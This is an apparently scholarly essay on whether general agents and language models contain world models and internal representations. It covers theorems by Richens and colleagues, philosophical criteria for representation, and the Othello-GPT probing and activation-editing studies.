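Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, then levelled off at 0.031. For agents trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155. Those agents had tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action only about five times on average, so most of the remaining error presumably came from what they had got wrong about the environment.

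All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure could still recover fairly accurate probabilities when the agents did well on average. However, every agent planned with an explicit learned model. The procedure had no access to this model, so the results show that one can recover a model from an agent's choices alone, but not that an agent built without a model would acquire one.

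Another version of the theorem applies to an agent that acts nearly optimally according to its own beliefs, which may be false. The same procedure then recovers the agent's own model, including its mistakes. This would be closer to finding a representation, because representations can be wrong, but this version assumes that the agent has a model.

### Agents that care only about the next step

A second theorem concerns agents whose goals are all about the state immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect success at such goals puts no limits on any individual transition probability. This is because, in an environment where all actions have the same effects, every policy is perfect whatever the probabilities are, so an agent's choices cannot rule out any value for any of them.

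The choices can still show how actions compare. Suppose a perfect agent needs a door to be open at the next moment, and it pushes the door instead of pulling it. Pushing must then be at least as likely to work as pulling. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely any action is to work.

Calling out a legal Othello move is a task of this short-sighted kind. The first theorem also assumes that the agent always sees the current state, but the crow can't see the board. The theorem is only about what the agent must know about how states change. So neither theorem shows that the crow must keep track of the discs.

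### Randomised agents and hidden states

Two papers from 2026 relax these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) lets the agent choose its actions at random, as long as δ is below one half. Without that limit, the robot could toss a coin to choose its button. It would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and an observer could learn nothing about the door from its choices. The guarantee is somewhat weaker for randomised agents. For *P* = 0.5, δ = 0 and *n* = 101, the bound rises from 0.07 to about 0.11.

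Cifuentes shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The observer can ask the robot to choose between a run of openings and a run of failures, with no need to count openings. When *P* = 0.7, three openings in a row are more likely than a single failure (34% against 30%), but four in a row are less likely (24%). A perfect agent's choices in these two cases show that *P* is between about 0.68 and 0.72, a much narrower range than five pushes gave.

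Cifuentes proves that the transition probabilities are still recoverable when the agent can't tell which state it is in, even if all states look identical to it. This works because the goals refer to the actual states and have no time limit. A blind robot that moves at random will eventually have pushed the door fifty times, although it won't know when. It can do as well as any other robot if it presses the right button at the start, which requires knowing how often the door opens but not where the door is. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is counterintuitive and notes that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes. In a world where everything looks the same, an agent with goals of that kind wouldn't need to know the probabilities.

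Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, takes an approach that is more relevant to the crow. Nayebi asks what the agent must remember, rather than how to recover the hidden process, because different hidden processes can produce exactly the same observations. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening after one list of calls and a 10% chance after another, and the crow must bet on whether it will happen. If both lists leave the crow in the same internal state, it will bet the same way after both, or choose at random with the same probabilities. Averaged over the two lists, it will win exactly half its bets, when it could have won 90%. A crow that wins more than half must therefore remember something that differs between the lists. Nayebi's theorems make this precise for randomised agents that do well on average, even if they don't succeed at every goal.

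A lookup table can meet this requirement. The long table for noughts and crosses separates every list of moves from every other, including lists that lead to the same position. Nayebi's proof that successful agents must make equivalent internal distinctions assumes that they make no unnecessary ones, much as Wentworth assumes minimal storage. So competence can force a system to tell different situations apart, but something else has to make it treat equivalent situations as the same. For neural networks, that might be a tendency to learn simple solutions. *When do neural networks learn world models?* (2025) proves that a network with such a tendency, trained on enough tasks, recovers the hidden variables behind its data, although this depends on the network's architecture.

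### What "contains" means

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove that a general agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. They say that this doesn't show that the agent uses a model, for planning or anything else, and they make no deeper claim about what it knows. Their conference paper was titled *General agents need world models*, and a later version replaced "need" with "contain". Both words suggest something inside the agent, but "contain" may mean only that an observer could compute the probabilities from the agent's choices.

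One argument for this reading is that something can determine a fact without making it available. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but a person who has memorised the number may not know them. An agent could similarly have memorised its choices. The proof needs only the either-or goals, and an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions. With fifty attempts at each, *k* can take 51 values, so a table of 102,000 entries could store every choice of button. Another 400 entries would give the agent a route from any state to any other. This agent would fit easily on a phone, and an observer could recover the transition probabilities from its choices. But none of its entries stands for a probability, and it would have no way to pursue a goal that wasn't in the table.

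On the other hand, the information must come from the agent. The procedure is the same for every agent and environment and includes no facts about the door, so if it returns 0.7, that number must have come from the robot's choices. Savage's method, by contrast, fits beliefs to preferences without guaranteeing that the beliefs are accurate. The robot's success also depends on the information. If the door began to open only 30% of the time and the robot's internal states stayed the same, it would press the wrong button for some values of *k*. And since those internal states produce its choices, they must carry the information too, as Richens and colleagues point out. All of this is true whether or not anyone runs the procedure.

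The table is also a weaker objection to the theorem as stated, which requires competence at all goals of up to *n* steps. Cifuentes notes that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with *n*, so for large *n* a full table is as impractical as it was for Othello. The agent would need something more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate, although the proof doesn't depend on this.

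"Contains" is best read as describing a fact about the agent, but not yet an internal model that it can use. One robot might store 0.7 in one place and calculate every choice from it, while another looks up the same choices in a table. If someone changed the stored number to 0.3, the first robot's switching point for five pushes would move from 4 to 1, and its choices for every other goal that involves the door would change to match. Changing one entry in the second robot's table would alter only one choice. Before any change, the two robots have the same policy, so a procedure that examines only the policy must give the same result for both. Telling them apart requires looking inside or intervening there, although Richens and colleagues warn that researchers using some intervention tests risk assuming the model they are trying to find.

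## What makes an internal state a representation

The robot that calculates from a stored 0.7 and the robot that looks up its choices in a table both have internal states that determine which button they press, but only the first seems to have a state that stands for how often the door opens. Explaining this difference requires an account of what it means for a state to stand for something. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) argues that scientists often assume such an account without giving one. As a graduate student in the 1980s, he asked researchers how exactly the units in their neural networks functioned as representations, and they often shrugged and replied, "what else could they be doing?"

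Anyone who calls a physical state a representation should explain how it serves as one inside the system. Ramsey calls this demand the "job description challenge". If we can explain everything the state does without mentioning that it stands for something, calling it a representation adds nothing.

### A thermostat and a map

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that shrink by different amounts as they cool, so the strip bends when the room gets colder. When it bends far enough, it closes a circuit and the furnace starts. We can explain this fully without saying that the strip stands for anything. Ramsey calls such states receptors, because they respond reliably to some condition and then cause something else to happen, and he considers "relay circuit" a better name for them than "representation". According to a review by Sprevak, Ramsey thinks scientists could redescribe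 most of their supposed representations as relays or dispositions with little change to their work.

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the best-known defence of receptors as representations. He argued that engineers put the strip in the switch because its shape depends on the temperature, so what the strip indicates explains why it is there. Ramsey replies that this explains how the strip got its job, but the job is still to act as a relay. In *Representation Re-construed*, Akagi notes that the receptor notion covers edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, but also a Venus flytrap's mechanism for detecting prey. Akagi defends the notion for systems that people regard as organisms. This restriction excludes the thermostat, but whether a neural network's states count as representations would then depend partly on how people regard the network.

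Ramsey contrasts receptors with maps, using two imaginary driverless cars that have to get round an S-shaped bend. One has a rod that sticks out at the side. When a wall pushes the rod in, the steering wheel turns away from the wall. The other car has an S-shaped groove inside it. A rudder moves along the groove as the car advances, and the front wheels point wherever the rudder points. To explain why the second car gets round the bend, we have to mention that the groove has the same shape as the road. Ramsey accepts that the groove is a representation, and so are the models and simulations that older computational theories of the mind describe.

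Ward (2026) extends the challenge to states that direct action, such as a thermostat's setting. On Ward's view, such a state is a representation only if it can help bring about an outcome through different kinds of behaviour. The thermostat's setting doesn't qualify because it can only switch a furnace on and off, whereas a person who wants the room at 20°C can light a fire, shut a window or complain to the landlord.

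Philosophers have proposed several conditions that an internal state must meet to be a representation. The most common, none of which is enough by itself, are that the state carries information, that its structure matches the structure of what it stands for, that the system uses it, and that it can be wrong.

### Carrying information

A state *R* carries information about a fact *Z* if knowing *R* reduces uncertainty about *Z*. The usual measure is

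*I*(*R*; *Z*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z*|*R*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the entropy of *Z*, and *H*(*Z*|*R*) is the entropy that remains once *R* is known. If the disc on D4 is equally likely to be black or white, its entropy is one bit. A seed that matches the disc 90% of the time leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries about 0.53 bits of information.

Many things carry information about something without representing it. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, gives the examples of smoke, which carries information about fire, and tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Similarly, a tape recording of the calls in an Othello game carries complete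 information about every disc but doesn't represent the disc on D4 as black.

Information is also symmetric. The disc carries exactly as much information about the seed as the seed does about the disc, but only the seed could represent anything.

### Matching structure

On a contour map, lines lie close together where the ground is steep. Craik saw the same kind of match between Kelvin's tide predictor and the tide. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) defines a structural correspondence as a mapping from internal states to external things that preserves a pattern of relations. In the simplest case, two internal states *a* and *b* stand in some relation exactly when the things they map to, *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*), stand in a corresponding relation.

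Researchers have found many such matches in language models. Williams describes work by Abdou and colleagues, who gave three models prompts containing colour words. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, although the match was modest. Gurnee and Tegmark found a direction in models' activations along which historical events lie roughly in the order they happened.

According to Artiga (2026), many philosophers hold that using correspondences like these helps make a mechanism a clear case of representation rather than a mere detector. The use is essential because correspondences are very easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 in reply to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the world outside our minds. Newman argued that any collection with the right number of things has any given structure, under some relation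 or other. So saying only that the world has a certain structure tells us little more than how many things are in it.

To see the difficulty, suppose a flat has a kitchen, hall, study and bedroom in a row, in that order. A robot has four memory cells, with cell 1 linked to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4.

| Cell | One assignment | Another assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kitchen | Study |
| 2 | Hall | Kitchen |
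| 3 | Study | Bedroom |
| 4 | Bedroom | Hall |
| Linked cells go with | Rooms that are next to each other | Rooms that are not next to each other |

Both assignments are perfect correspondences. We can pair the cells with the rooms in 24 ways, and each pairing matches the links to some relation among the rooms. The same is true of any four mugs in the kitchen cupboard. If no familiar relation among the mugs fits, we can invent one by calling two mugs "partners" whenever we have paired them with linked cells. If structural correspondence were enough for representation, the robot's memory would represent the flat, the mugs and every other set of four things.

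### Use by the system

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea requires that a system exploit the correspondence between the relations among its internal states and the relations among things outside it. Williams divides this requirement into two parts. The system's processing must be causally sensitive to the internal relations, and its success must depend on how well they match the external ones.

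Suppose the robot's sensors switch on cell 1 in the kitchen, cell 2 in the hall, cell 3 in the study and cell 4 in the bedroom. To reach a room, the robot finds the chain of links from its present cell to the cell for that room, then follows signs on the doors to visit the rooms in that order. To get from the kitchen to the bedroom, it looks for the door to the hall, then the study, then the bedroom. If someone rewires the cells so that the chain runs 1–3–2–4, the robot will look in the kitchen for a door to the study and get stuck. The robot is therefore causally sensitive to the links. If builders then swap the hall and the study, the rewired robot will succeed, and one with the old wiring will get stuck. So success depends on whether the links match the layout of the flat.

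The use condition answers Newman because the sensors and signs connect cell 1 with the kitchen, so the second assignment in the table plays no part in how the robot works. Rearranging the mugs does not affect how well the robot makes its deliveries. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) similarly requires that "stable bridge principles" connect an internal model to its target, and also that the model track real regularities and support reliable predictions.

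A correspondence can fail either part of Shea's requirement. The colours of a person's neurons might happen to match some pattern in the person's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to those colours. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the distances between those patterns, the asteroids have nothing to do with whether the frog catches flies.

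The system must also use the state in a way that suits its supposed content. *Representation in large language models*, by Yetman, gives the example of a map of Toronto that someone uses only to soak up spilled milk. Yetman objects, however, to making success part of the definition, because a person who always lines up the map's compass rose backwards will reliably get lost but still has a map. Yetman instead requires that the information enable behaviour that stays consistent under small changes in conditions, whether that behaviour succeeds or fails. This seems right about paper maps, which have a settled meaning before anyone uses them. A state inside a network gets its meaning partly from how the rest of the network reads it, so it is less clear what a consistently backwards reading would be.

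Accidental matches are a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' 2024 proposal that as AI models grow, their internal structures become more alike because they all approximate the same reality. Gröger and colleagues later proved that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. When they corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, although some more local ones remained. Landau and Keren add that even a genuine similarity between two models doesn't determine what either represents.

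### The possibility of error

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) explains that, on a common way of using the words, information is always true, whereas a representation may be false. Smoke from a theatrical smoke machine may mislead the audience, but the smoke itself is not false. The crow's seeds, however, misrepresented the board after the prank.

The thermostat is harder to classify. If someone holds a lighter under the strip, the furnace will stay off even in a freezing room. We could say that the strip misrepresents the room as warm, or that it correctly represents its own temperature. The engineers meant it to respond to the room, so by their purposes this is an error. Wu's standard is stricter and requires that a misrepresentation count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only to an observer.

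In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding counts a state as an incorrect representation if it leads the rest of the system to treat an input as having a property that the input lacks. Being able to fail is not enough to make a state a representation, since a kettle can fail to boil water without misrepresenting anything.

### Turning the conditions into tests

Harding proposes tests of information, use and misrepresentation for whether a language network's internal state represents a property. The state passes the information test if researchers can train a probe to recover the property from new activations. For example, a probe might predict whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

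To test whether a network uses information about grammatical number, researchers change its activations so that probes can no longer detect whether the subject is singular, while their readings of other properties stay about the same. If the network uses that information, its output should get worse in the expected way. For example, suppose it gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% as the next word after "the man with the children". After the change, the two probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the network switches to "was" instead, the researchers have probably disturbed its information about tense.

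To test for misrepresentation, researchers would make the opposite kind of change. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers could adjust the activations until probes classify the word as a noun, again changing nothing else. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word.

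Real experiments can only approximate these tests. Nobody can train every plausible probe or hold every other property fixed, so the evidence comes in degrees. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria to a case simple enough to follow completely. A small network compares pairs of inputs, and part of it registers whether two faces show the same expression. If this part registers a match when the expressions differ, that helps explain why the network gives the wrong answer.

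Harding regards the three criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, and stipulates which task the network is performing. Stipulating the task makes the tests usable, but leaves open what a state is about when several descriptions of the task fit.

### The board or the moves?

Suppose a state in an Othello network passes all of Harding's tests for the colour of D4. Since the moves determine the position, the state also tracks something about the earlier moves. What makes it a representation of the board rather than of those moves?

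Jerry Fodor raised a general version of this question, known as the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren illustrate it with a brain state that occurs when a person sees a dog. In poor light, a horse may cause the same state. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about dogs or badly lit horses, and the person who took the horse for a dog made no mistake. The state also correlates with a certain pattern of light on the retina, so it is unclear why it is about the dog rather than the light.

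Experiments can rule out some accounts of what a state represents. The Othello moves C4, C3, D3 lead to the same position as D3, C3, C4. A state that represents the order of the moves should differ between the two sequences, while one that represents the position should have the same effects after both. But this test can't separate "D4 is black" from "the moves so far are among those that leave D4 black", because both descriptions are true of exactly the same games. Harding accepts that if researchers can't vary one property without the other, it may be genuinely indeterminate which one the state represents.

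The way later layers use the state gives some evidence of what it represents. If D4 were black after the moves C4 and C3, Black could play B2, because the white disc on C3 would lie between B2 and D4. A network that works this out by combining its states for C3 and D4 is treating the squares as points on a line. We can describe that calculation much more simply in terms of discs and lines than in terms of sets of move lists.

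Suppose the players are using a real board and, after C4 and C3, forget to turn D4 back to white. The crow's seeds follow the rules, so they show D4 as white. They match the position that the calls determine, but not the disc on the table. Which of these matters depends on what the seeds are for. If the crow gets peanuts for calling moves that the players will accept, it will lose peanuts by relying on the seeds, because the players will reject D3. If it gets peanuts for following the official rules, it can still rely on the seeds.

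Teleosemantic theories hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and that its function comes from its history. A frog will snap at any small black thing that flies past. Frogs kept this habit because such things were usually food, so a frog that swallows a flying pellet has made an error. Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment is a well-known challenge to these theories. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a person. The copy has no history, so on this view its brain states would have no functions and would represent nothing. Shea accepts this for the first moments, but argues that the copy's states would acquire content as it learned from the results of its actions. Learning can provide a suitable history for a neural network too.

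### The world or the text?

Language models raise the same question on a larger scale. Williams recounts a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an underwater cable and listens to two stranded people exchanging telegraph messages. It learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually takes over one side of the conversation. Bender and Koller argue that it still does not know what a coconut is. Their argument is most convincing if a state can be about coconuts only through causal contact with them. An internal structure that matches the world might be another way for a state to be about them.

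A language model's internal states might match the similarities between colours only because they match patterns in text. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that reflect how similar the colours are, so a model that matches those patterns of use will also match the colours. Williams argues that we can credit the model with representing colours only if its match with the colours, and not just its match with the text, explains its success.

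This depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard the news. A model that answers "Warsaw" names the wrong capital but correctly predicts what people would write. Williams looks to the model's training to decide which standard applies. Models first learn to predict the next word, so "Warsaw" is a success at that stage. Many are then trained further using people's ratings of their answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. These ratings depend partly on whether the answers are true, so "Warsaw" would be a failure for such a model.

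Even a model that has only learned to predict words might represent the world to help it do so. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it might start with the true capitals and then introduce errors. Williams suggests testing this with cases where facts and word associations differ. For example, "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match the true capitals more closely and, in a separate test, to match the associations more closely. If the first adjustment improves the model's predictions more, the model is exploiting a correspondence with the world.

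Nobody had run this full comparison when Williams wrote. Chen and colleagues had done part of it. They shifted models' activations for city names away from the cities' true locations, which made the models worse at naming the cities' countries, but they did not try the rival adjustment. They also scored the answers for factual accuracy. By Williams's standard, they should have measured how well the models predicted text, because the models had only been pretrained.

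Authors disagree about whether language models have representations. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière require that a state carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and that it have a suitable history of selection. They argue that training on human ratings can provide this history, and that learning to predict text may do so by itself in limited domains. Goldstein and Levinstein think language models satisfy the main conditions of all the leading theories of representation. Wu thinks it is unclear whether language models represent anything, because a network might respond only to where a state falls in a statistical pattern, however complex, and not to what the state is about.

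Othello is an unusually favourable case for representing something beyond the text, because its rules link every list of moves to exactly one position, and that position determines which moves can come next. No such rule links what people write about Poland to the location of its capital.

### Doing without representations

Some researchers doubt that intelligent behaviour needs representations. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks described robots built in layers that connect sensing to action without a central model. One layer steers the robot away from obstacles, another makes it wander, and a third sends it towards distant places that look worth visiting. The robot doesn't need to remember where a chair is, because its sensors will detect the chair when the robot gets close.

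This works well as long as the relevant facts are available to the senses, but the crow can't see D4. Although a network can reread the whole list of moves at every step, a little like a robot rechecking its sensors, it still has to work out something about the colours or find a shortcut that avoids them.

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the Watt governor to make a different case. This device kept steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turned a spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. As the engine sped up, the balls swung outwards and the arms rose, which partly closed the steam valve and slowed the engine down. In a simple governor at a steady speed, the angle θ between the arms and the spindle satisfies

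cos θ = *g* / (*l*ω²),

where *l* is the length of the arms, ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With arms 30 cm long, the angle is about 34° at 60 turns a minute and 53° at 70.

Van Gelder denied that the angle represents the engine's speed. The equation holds only when the speed is steady, and the rest of the time the angle and the speed continually change each other. He argued that a pair of equations describing this mutual influence explains everything the governor does, without mentioning representation. William Bechtel replied that the angle does stand in for the speed, because the valve responds to the angle and this keeps the engine at the right speed.

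On a lenient reading, the governor meets all four conditions. The angle carries information about speed, higher speeds go with wider angles, the valve uses the angle, and if rust jams the arms in a low position, the valve will stay open as if the engine were slow. So the four conditions don't guarantee that a state meets Ramsey's challenge. Unlike the governor, Ramsey's second car has a state that can guide behaviour when the thing it stands for is out of reach. The groove can steer the car round a bend that nothing on the car has touched. An internal Othello board would be similar, since the network never has contact with the discs.

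Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), keeps the internal structure but takes a more modest view of its content. She argues that a computational theory explains a mechanism by identifying the mathematical function it computes. She calls the claim that its states are about edges, faces or discs a "gloss", which theorists add to connect the mathematics with the ability they want to explain. Suppose a factory used a grid of hot and cold tiles that happened to follow the rules of Othello. The Othello network could predict which tile would change next with exactly the same calculations. Only the gloss would change, from black and white discs to hot and cold tiles.

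Defenders of a more robust view can reply that the network's success also needs explaining. It does well at Othello because its states match the discs, and it would do well in the factory because those states would match the tiles. Egan's view is compatible with this, and with every experiment that Harding and Williams propose. But Egan treats the choice between "D4 is black" and "the moves so far are among those that leave D4 black" as a question of which description is more useful to the theorist, not as a further fact about the network. Wu points out that this leaves open what about the system itself qualifies it for such a gloss when a pond does not qualify.

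## The Othello network and the dispute over what it learned

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment behind the story of the crow. They read the state of the Othello board from a network's activations, then edited the activations to change the board state they represented. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes this study and a 2023 follow-up as perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models develop world models. Later work has confirmed the main results, but researchers still disagree about whether the network has a model of the game or only a large collection of local rules.

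### Learning legal moves from lists

The network is a small transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots. Each of its eight layers computes 512 numbers for every move in the list. Each move is entered as an arbitrary label for one of the 60 squares that start out empty. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C3, or that the labels stand for places at all. After each move, the network gives every label a probability of coming next.

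Li and colleagues trained one copy of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Strategy doesn't help predict such games, so the best the network can do is spread its probability evenly over the legal moves, and to do that it has to tell them apart from the illegal ones. They trained a second copy on only about 140,000 championship games.

On new games, the first copy's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, or about once in 170 games. The rate was 5.17% for the championship copy and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of Black's four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate on the excluded games was 0.02%, which memory of whole games can't explain. But a network could learn shortcuts from the remaining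 games and apply them to the excluded ones, so the test doesn't show that it tracks the discs.

### Finding the board and changing it

Li and colleagues next trained two kinds of probe to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. For each label, a linear probe multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results, then it picks the label with the highest total. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, so it can combine the numbers in more complicated ways.

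The linear probes were wrong about more than 20% of squares at every layer, which is not much better than guessing the colours. Discs fill about 53% of the board on average, so a probe that identified every occupied square but picked colours at random would be wrong about 26.5% of the time. The nonlinear probes had an error rate of only 1.7% at the seventh layer. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network, so the probe's extra layer could not produce the board by itself.

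The researchers then edited the activations. Suppose the moves so far are C4 and C3, so D4 is white, and they want the activations to encode a black disc there instead. Starting at the fourth layer, they adjusted the activations *x* in small steps,

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*,

where *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board and α sets the size of the step. The next layer partly undid the change, because it also drew on activations that the edit had not touched. They therefore repeated the procedure at every later layer.

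In this example, a successful edit should make the network stop predicting D3 and start predicting B2 and F6. To score the edits, Li and colleagues took as many of the network's top predictions as the altered board had legal moves, then counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Over 1,000 test cases, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the edits and 0.12 with them. Every illegal move included also displaced a legal one, so errors came in pairs, and at most 60 of the 1,000 edits led to any mistake.

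A further 1,000 cases used altered boards that no legal game can reach, so the network can't have memorised which moves usually follow them. The edits reduced the average number of errors in these cases from 2.59 to 0.06. Whatever the network learned about working out legal moves from the discs also works on boards unlike any in its training.

Li and colleagues also changed one square at a time and measured the effect on the probability of the network's top move. In the copy trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship copy, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because experts choose their moves with the whole board in mind.

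### "Mine" and "yours"

The nonlinear probes left some doubt because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they may have worked out the board themselves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by changing the labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by colour. With these labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. With black and white labels, linear probes reached only 75% and nonlinear ones 98.7%. Probes can mislead in other ways, but a linear probe computes only a weighted sum, which is too simple to work out a long series of flips, so the network must have done most of that computation.

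The two sets of labels are related like this:

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Disc is "mine" | Black | White |
| Disc is "yours" | White | Black |

A linear probe can't read colours from a network that encodes "mine" and "yours", because its weights are fixed. It would have to count "mine" as evidence for black on Black's turns and for white on White's turns. A nonlinear probe can adjust for whose turn it is, which explains why it succeeded in the first study.

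The new labels also made editing simpler. For each square, the "mine" probe gives a direction, a fixed pattern of 512 numbers. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of this pattern to the activations at each layer to turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the current player's. The edited predictions had 0.10 errors on average, about as few as with the earlier method. Adding the pattern for "empty" erased a disc, and the predictions then averaged 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

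If the crow used this code, a person looking for a picture of the board could easily decide that the seeds had nothing to do with the game. After C4 and C3 it is Black's turn, so the black disc on D5 is "mine" and the white disc on C3 is "yours". Suppose Black plays C2, which flips C3 to black. It is now White's turn, so the black disc on D5 has become "yours" and the crow must change its seed. The disc on C3 has changed colour but is still "yours", so its seed stays the same. The crow has to swap the seeds for all the old discs that didn't flip and leave alone the seeds for those that did.

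Nanda and colleagues warn researchers against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. A failed probe is evidence only that the network doesn't encode the categories the researchers chose in a form the probe can read. In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are more natural categories than "black" and "white" for predicting legal moves, because the same rule applies to both players.

But researchers who can keep changing their categories until something fits risk facing Newman's objection that some match is always available. The labels "mine" and "yours" are much less arbitrary than that, because the same labels work for every square and every game, and edits based on them change the network's predictions in the expected way. The network's own layers also begin by taking weighted sums of activations, so the next layer can directly use any fact that a linear probe can read.

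Nanda and colleagues illustrate the remaining problem by imagining a network that models the physical world. When it computes the gravitational force between two objects, one of its neurons (units that each compute a single number) outputs the square of the distance between them. We could say that the neuron represents distance nonlinearly or that it represents squared distance linearly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that which feature is natural may be "in the eye of the beholder". But the network uses the number to compute gravitational force, which in Newton's law depends on squared distance, and this is a reason to prefer describing the feature as squared distance.

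### Networks that make little use of their board

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks with one to eight layers. Even the smallest, with one layer, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the largest network, where they identified about 91% of squares correctly. Yet editing the internal representation of the board in the one-layer networks did not change their predictions to match the edited board. In a four-layer network, the edits worked much as they did in the largest one. So a network can learn to play mostly legal moves, and represent the board in a way that probes can read, without basing its moves on that representation.

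The 91% figure is also less impressive than it sounds. Hazineh and colleagues found that parts of the one-layer network gathered information from only one player's moves. A record of who first played on each square would give the right owner for every disc that had never flipped or had flipped back.

Even the eight-layer network may not always depend on its internal representation of the board. When Hazineh and colleagues edited this representation one layer at a time, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, although probes could read the board there almost perfectly. The researchers suggest that the network has already used the board before those layers, and that late in the game it may rely on surface statistics.

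Nanda and colleagues similarly found that, from about the thirtieth move on, the network often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than it had the complete board. As the second half of the game goes on, fewer squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler method might be enough. But when they edited the network's internal board at every layer in late positions, the predictions still changed as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. Editing a single layer may fail because the network can still use the information in the other layers. The most likely explanation of both results is that the network uses its internal board throughout the game but can often predict legal moves without it near the end.

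### A bag of heuristics?

A person who follows a game of Othello updates the board after each move, but a transformer can't do this for a whole game. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that a transformer layer can't use what later layers have worked out about earlier items in the sequence. Each update that builds on the previous one therefore needs its own layer, and the network's eight layers are far too few for 60 moves, so it must work out the board largely in parallel. It does encode which discs the last move flipped, and Nanda and colleagues found that removing this information from a disc affects the predicted moves. But it can't reach the current position by applying all the flips in order, so it has a state model of the board but no transition model that it applies move by move.

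In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues looked for the method the network uses instead, and found neurons that seem to follow rules of thumb. One early neuron becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the network's encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is right if the move has captured the discs on B4 and C4. But the neuron becomes active regardless of who owned those discs, so it sometimes makes the network's encoding of the board less accurate, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

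Other neurons detect the patterns that make a move legal. For example, Black can play B2 if C3 is white and D4 is black. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each became active almost exactly when the board contained at least one of a small set of such patterns. They also found neurons that respond to the number of moves played, which is useful because corner squares are rarely legal early in the game. Their best guess was that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics", although they could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact method.

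In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for rules that would predict each neuron's activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. These rules explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one of the later layers. When the researchers replaced such neurons across whole layers with their rules, the network still predicted legal moves well. Removing the neurons instead made its performance drop sharply.

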